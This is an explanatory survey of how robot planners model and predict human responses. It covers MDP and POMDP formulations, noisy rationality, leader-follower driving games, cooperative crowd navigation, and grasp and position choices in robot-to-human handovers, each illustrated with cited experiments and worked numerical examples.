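# Human models in robot planning: how robots predict people's responses to their actions

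## How a robot plans around people

A human model is the part of a robot's planner that predicts what a person will do, think or feel, often in response to the robot's own actions. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot arm passes dirty utensils to a person washing up at a sink. The arm can handle the spatula and the whisk, but it always drops the knife. When it moves towards the knife, the person can either fetch the knife themselves or let the arm try. The score stays the same if the person takes over and falls by 10 points if the arm drops the knife. Offering the knife therefore lowers the score by an average of 1 point if there is a 10% chance that the person lets the arm try, and by 9 points if the chance is 90%. To decide whether to offer the knife, the robot needs to predict the person's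 response as well as have information about the knife and its own motors.

Robots have long planned with models of physics. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argued that robots working near people also need models of cognition, because people watch the robot and change what they do. Without such models, self-driving cars have traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles, forecasting their paths and keeping clear. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe this approach as physically safe but defensive. In a bad case, the car never merges. Robots in homes face the same trade-off at closer range. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, list inaccurate prediction of human motion among the causes of safety failures,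 but also warn that a robot that only avoids contact may stop so often that nobody can work with it.

Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that a human model needs to be most accurate where the interaction's success depends most on what the person does, so it doesn't have to describe the whole person. At the sink, the model most needs to predict whether the person will take over or stay put. The exact path of the person's hand matters much less, at least until the hand and the robot's arm get close.

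### The planning loop

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the objects, the robot and the person. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent (a cost is a negative reward). The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent considers.

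The robot first observes the state, including what the person has just done. It then predicts how the person would respond to each of several possible plans, adds up the rewards along each predicted future, and picks the plan with the highest total. It carries out only the first action of that plan, then observes the new state and plans again. The simulated car in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) works this way at every step. The robot discards the rest of the plan because the later steps depend on a prediction of what the person will do, and people tend to depart from that prediction almost immediately.

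A person, unlike a falling box, may react to what the robot does, so the robot may need a separate prediction for each plan it considers. For example, a driver might hold their speed behind a car that stays in its lane but brake for one that starts to merge. A prediction of what a person will do if the robot follows a particular plan is called a *conditional prediction*. *CARE* (2026), a paper on robots that carry loads under human guidance, points out that a safety check may alter the robot's command before the motors receive it. The robot has then predicted the person's response to a movement it never makes.

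Some planners do not predict how people will respond to the robot's actions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small quadcopter around a walking person and assumed that the person would not react to it. This simplification is reasonable for a light drone that is meant to keep out of the way, and if the person does dodge, that helps avoid a collision. It would be a poor assumption for a robot carrying a table with someone. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) still lists forecasting human motion and force under hypothetical robot actions as future work for humanoids in physical contact with people.

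### Scoring a plan when the robot can see everything

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical form of this problem when the robot can observe the full state. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

The score of a policy π is its expected total reward:

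V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over everything uncertain, including the person's choices. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The robot looks for the policy with the highest V.

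With a person in the scene, the reward and the next state depend on two actions, the robot's (u_R) and the person's (u_H). Suppose the human model supplies the probability of each human action, given the state s and what the robot has just done. The robot can then average over those actions to get the probability of each next state s′:

P(s′ | s, u_R) = Σ P(u_H | s, u_R) × P(s′ | s, u_R, u_H), summing over every u_H

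After this step, the robot's planner treats the person as part of how the world responds to the robot, rather than as a separate decision-maker, so ordinary planning software can solve the problem. Zhang and Soh did this, using a language model's predictions in place of the person's unknown policy.

The phrase "given the state" is the weak point, because a person's response may depend on everything the robot has done so far. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) observe in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* that this history keeps growing until planning with it becomes extremely difficult. The robot therefore needs a summary of the history to plan with.

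### When part of the situation is hidden

The useful summary is often something about the person that the robot cannot observe and must infer, such as a goal, a driving style or (in Chen and colleagues' work) a level of trust. This is a *hidden state*. The robot's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible value of the hidden state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, plus a model of how likely each observation is in each state. Its policies choose actions based on beliefs because the robot cannot directly observe the true state.

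After every action and observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the values that made the observation likely. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, illustrate the framework with a classic puzzle in which one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides treasure. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door at once loses 45 points on average. After listening once, it would still lose 6.5 on average by opening the better door, but if two listens agree, its belief reaches 97% and opening that door gains about 6.7 on average. The agent therefore does better if it listens before opening a door. A car at a junction without signals has much the same choice. It can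 slow down, losing a little time, to learn what the pedestrians and other drivers intend, which may get it across sooner.

Planning with a POMDP can take a lot of computation. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon (nobody knows an efficient general method) and undecidable for an infinite one (no method can work in every case). Lauri and colleagues write that exact methods that compute a full policy in advance are practical only up to a few dozen states. Robots therefore use approximations, and one common approach is to run the planning loop with a belief in place of the state: the robot plans only from its current belief, acts, observes, updates the belief and plans again.

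### Two agents, two rewards

So far, the person has been represented by a set of probabilities. What people want is often the best clue to what they will do, so Dragan starts from a two-player game. The robot has a reward r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) and the person has a reward r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H). Both rewards depend on the state x of the world and the two agents, and on the actions of the robot, u_R, and the person, u_H. The parameters θ_R and θ_H describe each agent's preferences, such as how a driver weighs speed against a smooth ride, and neither agent necessarily knows the other's. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over the planning horizon.

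The problem is circular because the robot's best plan depends on what the person will do, which depends on what the person expects of the robot. Game theory's usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither agent can do better by changing only their own. Dragan argues that a robot shouldn't assume the person solves the whole game and plays their half of an equilibrium, for three reasons: the game is computationally intractable, it has many equilibria when the robot and the person have different rewards, and people don't make everyday decisions that way.

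The complaint about computation has weakened somewhat since 2017. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) find equilibria for simulated driving and racing scenes in seconds on ordinary hardware. Small games are easier still. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) re-solves a two-player carrying game at every step, planning one second ahead in ten steps. But a car at highway speed covers roughly 30 metres per second, and Engle and colleagues compute a solution once and then execute it because their method is too slow to replan in real time.

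A game between drivers can have several equilibria, and faster computers don't reduce their number. In one lane merge, Engle and colleagues' method produces four, from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one, depending on how they weight the cars' interests and the penalty for getting close. If every vehicle is a robot with the same weights, they can all settle on the same solution, but a human driver has not agreed to any weights. *A Data Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (2026) similarly argues that solving for both agents jointly suits centrally designed systems but is often unrealistic with people, who act on private objectives.

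A simple guessing game gives some idea of how people reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Someone who expects the others to average 50 would pick 33, someone who expects the others to think of that would pick 22, and so on. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) collects human results from earlier experiments, in which people in the laboratory averaged about 35, which corresponds to 0.87 steps of this reasoning. Even game theorists reached only 2.63 steps. I don't expect the exact depths to carry over to a highway merge, where drivers have years of practice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) says that people miss the equilibrium in a structured, repeated way, which may be the more useful finding because it gives a robot a pattern to model.

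### Noisy rationality

Most of the simpler models keep the idea that people pursue a reward and drop the idea that they do so perfectly. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Its usual formula, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. For Fisac and colleagues' walker, a shorter remaining route to the goal gives a higher value. The robot converts the right-hand side into probabilities by dividing it by its sum over all available actions. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best one.

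Suppose a person has two options and one is better by 2 points. At β = 1, the formula gives the better one a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. At β = 0.1, the probability is 55%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values, so adding 100 points to both options doesn't change them. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so a β from one task is of little use to a designer working on another task with differently scaled rewards.

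β also controls how much a robot learns from watching a person. Suppose the person at the sink wants either the sponge on the left or the towel on the right, and the robot starts with a belief of 50% for each. Reaching toward the wanted object is worth 2 points more to the person than reaching toward the other. At β = 1, one reach to the left raises the robot's belief that the person wants the sponge to 88%, and a second, independent reach to the left raises it to 98%. At β = 0.1, two reaches raise it only to 60%. A robot that sets β too high will become too confident about what careless people want.

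*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential model of choice by assuming that a person settles for choices that are good enough on average. Many patterns of choice would meet that standard, and the exponential one is the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions about the person.

The formula has a known flaw. If a person can pass to the left or to the right and the two paths are equally good, it gives each a 50% chance. If two more paths are added on the right, both nearly the same as the one already there, the predicted chance of going left falls to 25%, although nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* (2020) uses this example to argue that a model should account for how similar the options are. This matters for robots because a moving arm or car has many almost identical paths.

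A deeper objection is that some human errors are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Under the formula, a worse mistake is always less likely than a milder one. But someone who always grabs a mug in the most comfortable way, and then has to twist their wrist to put it on a shelf, makes the same mistake every time. Lowering β would only make the robot expect that person to act erratically.

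### Two meanings of "myopic"

Dragan calls people like the mug-grabber *myopic*, meaning that they are modelled as picking what is best at this moment and ignoring later costs. In symbols, a myopic person chooses u_H to maximise the reward at the current step, while a far-sighted person would maximise the sum over the whole horizon. This assumption applies only to the human model, so the robot itself can look as far ahead as its computer allows. It can also choose its own actions so that the person's short-sighted choice turns out well.

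In experiments on trust, researchers also use "myopic" to describe the robot. Chen and colleagues compare their planner with a "myopic strategy", and Zhang and Soh use a similar baseline in their sink experiment. A *myopic plan* ignores how the robot's actions will change the person's trust and so their later behaviour. A plan that accounts for every utensil left in the tray can still be myopic. A *lookahead plan* takes those changes in trust and behaviour into account, so a robot might pass the spatula first partly because of how a smooth handover will affect the person's willingness to let it try the next item.

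## Four assumptions about how people respond to a robot

Suppose a robot and a person are approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The robot gains 2 points if it goes and the person yields, and loses 10 if it goes and the person keeps walking. It gets 0 if it waits. If p is the chance that the person fails to yield, going is worth an average of

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

so going pays only if p is below 1 in 6. At p = 10%, the robot gains 0.8 on average by going. At 30%, it loses 1.6.

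The arithmetic is easy once the robot has a value for p, but to get one, it needs an assumption about what drives the person. Planners have mostly relied on four, ranging from the simplest, that the person ignores the robot, to the most complex, that the person has aims the robot must work out while it is moving.

### The person moves regardless of the robot

In the simplest model, which Fisac and colleagues used for their drone, the robot's action u_R drops out of the prediction:

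P(u_H | s, u_R) = P(u_H | s)

Robots often just forecast that each person will keep their present speed and direction. This takes little computation and works when there is plenty of room, but it works badly at the doorway. The robot forecasts that someone walking steadily towards the door will walk through it, so p is close to 1 and the robot waits, even if the person would gladly have stepped aside.

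In a crowd, the same assumption can make a robot stop moving, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010 as the *freezing robot problem*. Predictions of where someone will be become less certain further into the future. If a prediction can be off by 2 metres in any direction after a few seconds, each person might be anywhere in a circle of about 12.6 square metres. With one person for every 10 square metres of floor, the total area of the circles is greater than the area of the floor. The planner then finds no clearly safe path, so the robot stays put or takes an evasive detour, which may itself be unsafe.

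Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was about to walk could find every route through a dense crowd blocked. People get through because they make room for each other, and a forecast that ignores the robot's effect on them leaves out the room they would make for it.

In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a planner that counts on people to make room. It starts from a separate forecast for each walker, including the robot, and multiplies them together with a cooperation term ψ:

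P(everyone's paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

ψ contains a factor 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²) for every pair of walkers at every moment. Here d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets the safety margin and α (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and shrinks as they get close, so paths that collide become improbable. The robot finds the most probable set of paths for everyone, takes the next step of its own path, and repeats. It can now choose a route through a gap that doesn't exist yet if two people could open it with a small sidestep.

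The team sent a wheeled robot 6 metres across a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted that run as unsafe. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also modelled diners' likely destinations was unsafe in 19% of 108.

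The non-cooperative planner had the same information about people's likely destinations as the best cooperative planner, but did much worse than even the cooperative planner without that information. Knowing that people will make room apparently mattered more than knowing where they were going. The non-cooperative robot tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. A more cautious planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever it predicted trouble. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward altogether once the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre.

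The cooperative planner failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners were nearly shoulder to shoulder. The operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. People can make room only for a robot they have noticed, and the first version, a camera at about waist height with a laptop on top, was nearly invisible to diners in a crowd. The team filled it out to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. One diner who did notice the robot kept stepping in front of it as it turned to search for a way out.

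### The person is an ideal collaborator

The cafeteria planner chose everyone's paths together and then followed its own part. A robot can plan a whole task in this way if it assumes that the person has the same reward as the robot, r_H = r_R. It then looks for the best pair of action sequences:

(u_R*, u_H*) = argmax R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

"Argmax" means the choice that maximizes the expression after it. R_R is the robot's total reward over the planning horizon, and x⁰ is the starting state. Dragan compares this to treating the person as extra joints that the robot can move. At the doorway, if the best combined plan is for the person to pause, the robot sets p to 0 and goes.

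The assumption does well in shared tasks if the robot keeps replanning, even though it sounds reckless. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196 of them. Each participant directed a cartoon figure on a scooter, and a robot figure moved around the same screen. Together they had to visit five or six targets as quickly as possible, without communicating. Either could clear some targets alone, but others needed both there at once.

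Everyone worked with three robots. The fixed robot computed the best joint route at the start and stuck to its own part unless that became impossible. The reactive robot recomputed the joint route each time the person reached a target. The predictive robot recomputed it while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the software told the predictive robot which target the person had clicked. For the other half, the robot had to infer the target g from the person's movement, using noisy rationality and Bayes' rule:

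new belief in g ∝ old belief in g × exp(β × value of the person's new position if g is the target)

The value rises as the person gets closer to g.

The reactive robot finished a layout 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one on average. The robot that inferred the target saved another 0.47 seconds, and the one that was told the target saved 0.69. On a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency, participants rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one.

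The inferring robot achieved this although its best guess was wrong 27% of the time, and up to 41% on some layouts. Wrong guesses did limited damage because the robot kept revising them. Assuming ideal collaboration also did limited damage, because whenever the person departed from the joint plan, the robot computed the best plan from wherever they had ended up. The inferring robot even cleared slightly more targets alone than the robot that knew the person's choice, perhaps because wrong guesses sometimes sent it toward a different target.

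The size of these gains may not carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues chose layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, and participants only picked targets while the software drew the path. They also note that in factories, where someone schedules the work in advance, people have preferred robots that take the lead and give instructions.

The assumption fails more seriously when the two rewards conflict. A car that planned a merge this way would predict that the driver behind will brake whenever braking benefits the car's own passengers. A person who shares the robot's goal may still not look far enough ahead to do their part of the plan, so handover robots often model the person as myopic.

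### The person has their own aims and responds to the robot's plan

Other drivers want to reach their own destinations. The best-response model gives the person a separate reward, but avoids the circular reasoning of a full game by assuming that they take the robot's plan as fixed and do what is best for themselves:

u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

The robot then chooses the plan that turns out best for it once the person has responded:

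u_R* = argmax R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The robot leads, so it can choose an action partly for the reaction it will cause.

Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the speed of the car just ahead. If v is the driver's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead, the driver's reward might be −(v − 30)² − (v − w)². The driver's best response is then v = (30 + w)/2. If a robot car merges in front at 20 metres per second, the driver slows to 25, and if the robot then slows further, the driver slows by half as much. Real planners calculate the same kind of slope for a whole sequence of steering and braking, and use it to find which small change to their own plan would shift the driver in a useful direction.

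In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues estimated the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. They used recordings of a single driver in a simulator. The reward was a weighted sum of simple features, such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars.

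Ten licensed drivers then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside the robot car in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the comparison runs, the car had a reward only for its own safe and fast driving. In the test runs, it had an additional reward for a particular effect on the person, and the team measured that effect:

| Intended effect | What the robot car did | Measure | Result |
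|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Squared speed | Lower than in the comparison runs |
| Move the driver to one side | Blocked two lanes | Sideways position | Shifted in the intended direction, both left and right |
| Let the driver cross first | Backed up slightly at the intersection | Who crossed first | The driver crossed first significantly more often |

The planner found these manoeuvres by searching for actions whose predicted response scored well; nobody had programmed them. Many people would read the car backing up as a courteous signal, although the planner had no concept of signalling. Real drivers moved in the predicted direction, though they did not match the model exactly.

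The experiment shows that a car can influence drivers in a chosen direction, but not that this makes traffic flow better. The experiment also relied on a short planning horizon. The model assumes that the driver knows what the robot is about to do, which is plausible for the next moment or two of a merge but much less so for the next minute.

More recent work has found that people learn, which is a larger problem. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet a best-response car 36 times on simulated highways, intersections and roundabouts. The car was rewarded for slowing the person down without a collision. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and they passed significantly more often in the last encounters than in the first. Ten people who drove with a wheel and pedals also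 made significantly more progress by the end. They had practised beforehand without the robot until they reached expert-level scores, so their improvement probably didn't come only from learning to drive in the simulator.

The model had predicted the same response every time. The online participants learned to ignore the car, while those at the wheel learned to anticipate it and steer clear. I expect the effect to fade more slowly when the robot isn't working directly against the person, since these participants earned points for the progress that the car acted to prevent. But a commuter who meets the same kind of robot car every morning will have far more than 36 chances to learn.

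### The person's aims are hidden

A single reward function cannot describe both a driver who always lets others in and one who is looking at their phone. The robot can instead treat the person's reward parameters θ as a hidden state and update its belief b after each action it sees:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(u_H | x⁰, u_R, θ)

The last term usually comes from noisy rationality, as it does for Liu and colleagues' predictive robot, which only had to consider a few targets. Driving styles are harder to infer because θ can be any combination of weights on speed, safety and so on. Dragan describes a simpler approach, where the robot sorts drivers into a few styles and keeps a probability for each.

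A robot that only watches a driver may learn very little about them. An attentive driver and a distracted one look much the same on an empty road. The robot can learn more by doing something the two would react to differently, such as edging towards the driver's lane.

The doorway example shows the value of such a test. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. An attentive person fails to yield 2% of the time and a distracted one 50% of the time, so p is 26%. Going would lose 1.12 points on average, so the robot should wait.

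Now suppose the robot can edge forward first. Attentive people slow down 90% of the time, and distracted people 20% of the time. If the person slows, the robot's belief that they are attentive rises from 50% to 82%, p falls to about 11%, and going is worth 0.71. If they don't slow, the robot waits and gets 0. The person slows in 55% of cases, so edging forward is worth about 0.39 points. The robot should do it if the lost time, annoyance and added risk total less than that.

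A POMDP would make this calculation automatically, but solving one for continuous steering and braking is too slow. The planner that Dragan describes adds a bonus for information instead:

u_R* = argmax [ R_R + λ(H(b) − E[H(b′)]) ]

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a belief is, and λ sets how much the robot will give up to reduce that uncertainty. At the doorway, the initial 50–50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit. Edging forward would reduce this to 0.60 bits on average, so the bonus is 0.40λ. The bonus is the same whether or not the information would change the robot's decision, so a car with λ set too high could keep testing drivers unnecessarily.

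In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a robot car identified drivers' state significantly better by actively testing them than by watching them. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The robot car nudged towards their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. When the driver was distracted, the robot car tended to back off, for example by returning to its own lane. Some tests also helped the driver. To find out whether a driver wanted to merge, a simulated car slowed down and moved aside, which let the driver merge sooner.

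Edging towards a driver to test whether they are distracted is risky, because a distracted driver doesn't react. The autonomous car therefore needs enough space to retreat. In some simulator runs it came dangerously close to the other car or collided with it, and the researchers concluded that the ordinary reward for safety was too weak.

The inference can also go wrong if people know that the robot is learning from them. Dragan compares an expert with a teacher, who simplifies and exaggerates to make a point. In one of her examples, an expert with two equally good places to go heads straight for the nearer one, so a robot watching has trouble telling that the other is just as valuable. A teacher visits both, and a robot that mistakes this for ordinary behaviour would misread the detour.

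Sagheb and colleagues extend the hidden state to account for people who adapt. Their model has one hidden variable for the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and another for how that strategy changes in response to the robot. A car using it can predict that another aggressive merge will work today but make the human driver less willing to yield next week. In tests with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, robots using this model kept their influence on people through more than 25 repeated encounters better than robots using earlier methods did. Solving the model exactly is practical only for small problems, so larger ones need approximations.

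Another recent approach starts from how people already behave. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that decides whether to yield using data from human drivers at intersections where the right of way was unclear. In a virtual-reality driving study, people had better experiences with this car than with cars that always yielded or never did. The comparison with the car that always yielded suggests that people don't necessarily prefer the most deferential robot.

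### People who misjudge risk

All of these models can still mispredict what people do when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the person at the doorway can hurry through, with a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of a bump that makes them lose 10. Hurrying is worth 0.45 points on average, and waiting is worth 0. With β = 1, noisy rationality gives a 61% chance that they hurry.

But people often overweight small chances of a bad outcome. If this person treats the 5% chance as 15%, hurrying feels worth −0.65, and the predicted chance of hurrying falls to 34%. No value of β could produce this prediction, because noisy rationality always gives the better of two options at least a 50% chance.

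A *risk-aware* human model replaces the true probabilities and rewards in the formula with the distorted ones. Researchers tested one on a robot arm that stacked cups with people. The arm predicted that its partners would prefer a safer choice even when a riskier one was worth more on average, and it planned its movements to keep out of their way. The pairs finished more efficiently than when the arm assumed noisy rationality, and people preferred working with the risk-aware arm. The benefit depends on people facing uncertain outcomes, since otherwise there are no probabilities to misjudge.

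### Switching between models

A robot can use different models at different times. On an empty road, it may only need to assume that other cars will keep their speed, which leaves computing time for other tasks. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated car that chooses among three models. The fastest to plan with assumes constant velocity. The second assumes that the person plans for themselves and expects the robot to keep its speed, and planning with it takes about twice as long. The third is the best-response model, which takes about four times as long as the first.

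The car switches from model 1 to model 2 when the expected gain in reward is greater than the cost of the extra computation:

r(M₂) − r(M₁) > c × (T(M₂) − T(M₁))

r is the reward at the next step, T is the planning time and c is the price that the designer puts on computing time. If the cheapest model takes 1 unit of time and the best-response model takes 4, then at c = 0.1 the better model must add at least 0.3 to the reward.

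The car would have to plan with the more computationally demanding model to find out exactly what it would gain, which would use the computation it is trying to save. Sripathy and colleagues estimate the gain instead. They use what the person actually did last in place of the best model's prediction, and calculate how much a small adjustment to the current plan would improve the reward.

In one test, the car had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver behind made room. Only the best-response model predicted that the driver would yield. The switching car used that model for the merge and went back to a faster one afterwards. It needed much less computation than a car that used the best-response model throughout, and its reward was close to that car's.

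The three test scenarios used simulated drivers, and the designers had to set c, the penalty for computation, separately for each. A high penalty made the car switch models late, which reduced its reward when the merge was unavoidable. Looking only one step ahead also makes the car undervalue a good model when its benefit is delayed. In another test, the car had to make space and then wait for a driver to move into it, and it switched early enough only when c was very low.

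## Handing objects to people who choose the easiest grip

Someone taking a screwdriver from a robot usually wants to hold it comfortably and use it straight away. The robot is meant to make that possible, so the conflict of interest that complicates driving is mostly absent. But the robot has to decide how to hold the screwdriver before the person touches it, and that decision limits which grips the person can use.

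*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides a handover into two phases. The pre-handover phase includes any communication, the robot's grasp and its movement towards the person. The physical handover begins when the person's hand first touches the object and ends when the robot lets go completely. The robot makes most of its predictions in the first phase, when its force sensors have nothing to measure.

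### Choosing where to hold the object

The person can grip only the part of the object the gripper leaves free, so the robot needs to predict what they will do with it next. Someone about to tighten a screw needs the screwdriver's handle, so the robot should hold the shaft. If they only want to put the screwdriver in a drawer, the robot can hold it almost anywhere.

Planners that consider only stability tend to choose grasps that cover the part of an object a person would hold to use it. Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues generated 100 stable grasps for each of five objects in *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* (2020). More than 66% of the grasps for a mustard bottle, and more than 73% for each of the other objects, covered at least some of the part a person would hold.

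The team then measured the effect of this on 22 people, who took a drill, a mug, a mustard bottle, a pair of scissors and a screwdriver from a robot arm and used each one immediately, for example to cut through a cylinder of plasticine. The robot chose its grip only for stability in half of the 660 trials, and left the part that the person needed uncovered in the other half. With the second kind of grip, people finished the task significantly faster, less often had to shift the object in their hands first, and found the robot more collaborative. The difference was most noticeable for objects that people have to hold in a particular way to use.

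The time people took to reach for the object didn't change, so a robot that looked for hesitation during the reach would not have detected its mistake. The researchers picked the task-friendly grasps by hand and placed every object in the gripper themselves, so the experiment measured the benefit of a good prediction but didn't test whether a robot can make one.

Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, built a system that uses speech and gaze to infer which object a person wants. The person looks at a picture of a cluttered table on a screen and says what they want. Using words alone, the system identified the right object only 48% of the time, because the table often held several similar ones. It was right 83% of the time using gaze alone and 96% using both.

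If the person doesn't say how they want to hold the object, the software generates several likely positions for their hand. It then favours robot grasps that are far from the predicted hand and approach from a different direction. In tests on 50 randomly arranged scenes, with two objects chosen from each, the robot's grasp left the usual holding area free 76% of the time. When the person said which part they or the robot should hold, the grasp matched the instruction 92% of the time.

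The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the researchers attribute the lower one mainly to predicted hands that didn't match the way people normally hold the objects. Predicting the hand also made handovers slower. They took up to 55 seconds, compared with about 43 seconds when the person named a part. Ten people who tried the whole system generally liked it, apart from the wait. If a robot can ask which end of an unfamiliar object a person would like, it probably should.

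If a robot wrongly predicts how someone will grip a mug, the person fumbles for a moment, but the same mistake with a knife could leave them reaching for the blade. The robot should therefore hold the blade and offer the handle. Even a spoken request can be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues' handover system takes "Give me the knife by its handle" to mean that the person should get the handle, but the same words could describe how the robot should hold the knife. Predicted grips have a 24% failure rate, so a fixed rule for sharp objects seems much safer than a prediction.

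### Choosing where to offer it

People handing things to each other usually meet about halfway. A robot that copies this has to predict how far the person can comfortably reach and how they can turn their arm. If the prediction is wrong, the person has to stretch, twist their wrist or move closer to the robot. Ortenzi and colleagues' review gives the example of a mechanic lying under a car, who can hardly move towards the robot at all. Chen and colleagues' robot avoids this prediction by always offering the object at the same place near the user.

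The halfway point can also be too far for someone with limited arm movement. Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, designed a planner for such people. It first considers the grips the person might need for their next task, and picks the robot grasp that leaves the most distance to the nearest one. It then looks for a position that keeps the object away from the person's hand and face, and the gripper away from their hand. Anything closer than 5 centimetres gets a safety score of zero. Finally, it tries to minimise how far the person's hand must move, and rules out any reach longer than 75 centimetres. The last two aims conflict, because moving the object away from the person makes the handover safer but the reach longer.

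In a simulation of a human arm, taking an object offered 75 centimetres from the body required an average effort of 39 newton-metres at the joints. Offering it at 50 centimetres, with a grasp suited to the next task, reduced the effort to 20 newton-metres, and the new planner's choice reduced it to 12. The team then showed videos of the three kinds of handover to 259 people online, 71 of whom reported some impairment of arm movement. People with impaired movement favoured the new planner more than the others did. People with good mobility saw no significant difference in safety.

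A model trained on these preferences chose suitable handovers for new objects with an average accuracy of 90.8%. But the participants only watched the handovers, so the model learned what looked comfortable to them.

Minimizing effort in each handover may not be best for someone who takes parts from a robot all day. *Imposing Motion Variability for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* compares a robot that regularly varied where it offered the object with an "overassistive" one that constrained the receiver's movement. People turned their torsos and shifted their weight more with the first robot, and their posture scored better on widely used indicators of ergonomic risk. A planner that scores each handover separately would treat the extra movement only as a drawback.

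### Approaching the person

As the robot extends its arm, it has to predict when and where the person's hand will arrive. In handovers between people, the receiver often starts reaching while the giver's arm is still moving. A robot can forecast the rest of the reach by assuming that the hand will follow a smooth path, then correct the forecast as the hand moves. If the robot expects the hand too late, the person waits with their arm out, and if it expects the hand in the wrong place, the gripper may bump into it.

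Ortenzi and colleagues' review describes some ways to make handovers easier. People reach sooner when the robot uses gaze to signal what it is doing. One study suggests that they care more about a quick response than about exactly where the object ends up. But a robot that hurries people can make handovers faster and less pleasant, and its sudden movements could startle them.

The approach matters more if the robot is holding something sharp. In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a caregiving robot that cuts food near people. When someone approaches, the robot moves away and turns the blade away from them. It goes back to work after they leave.

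The robot does this with two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints are fixed in advance and include staying at least 10 centimetres from people while cutting. Soft constraints are other things to avoid, which a language model suggests based on a description of the scene. At each moment, the controller finds the movement closest to the planned one that satisfies all the hard constraints, and it relaxes soft ones if it has to.

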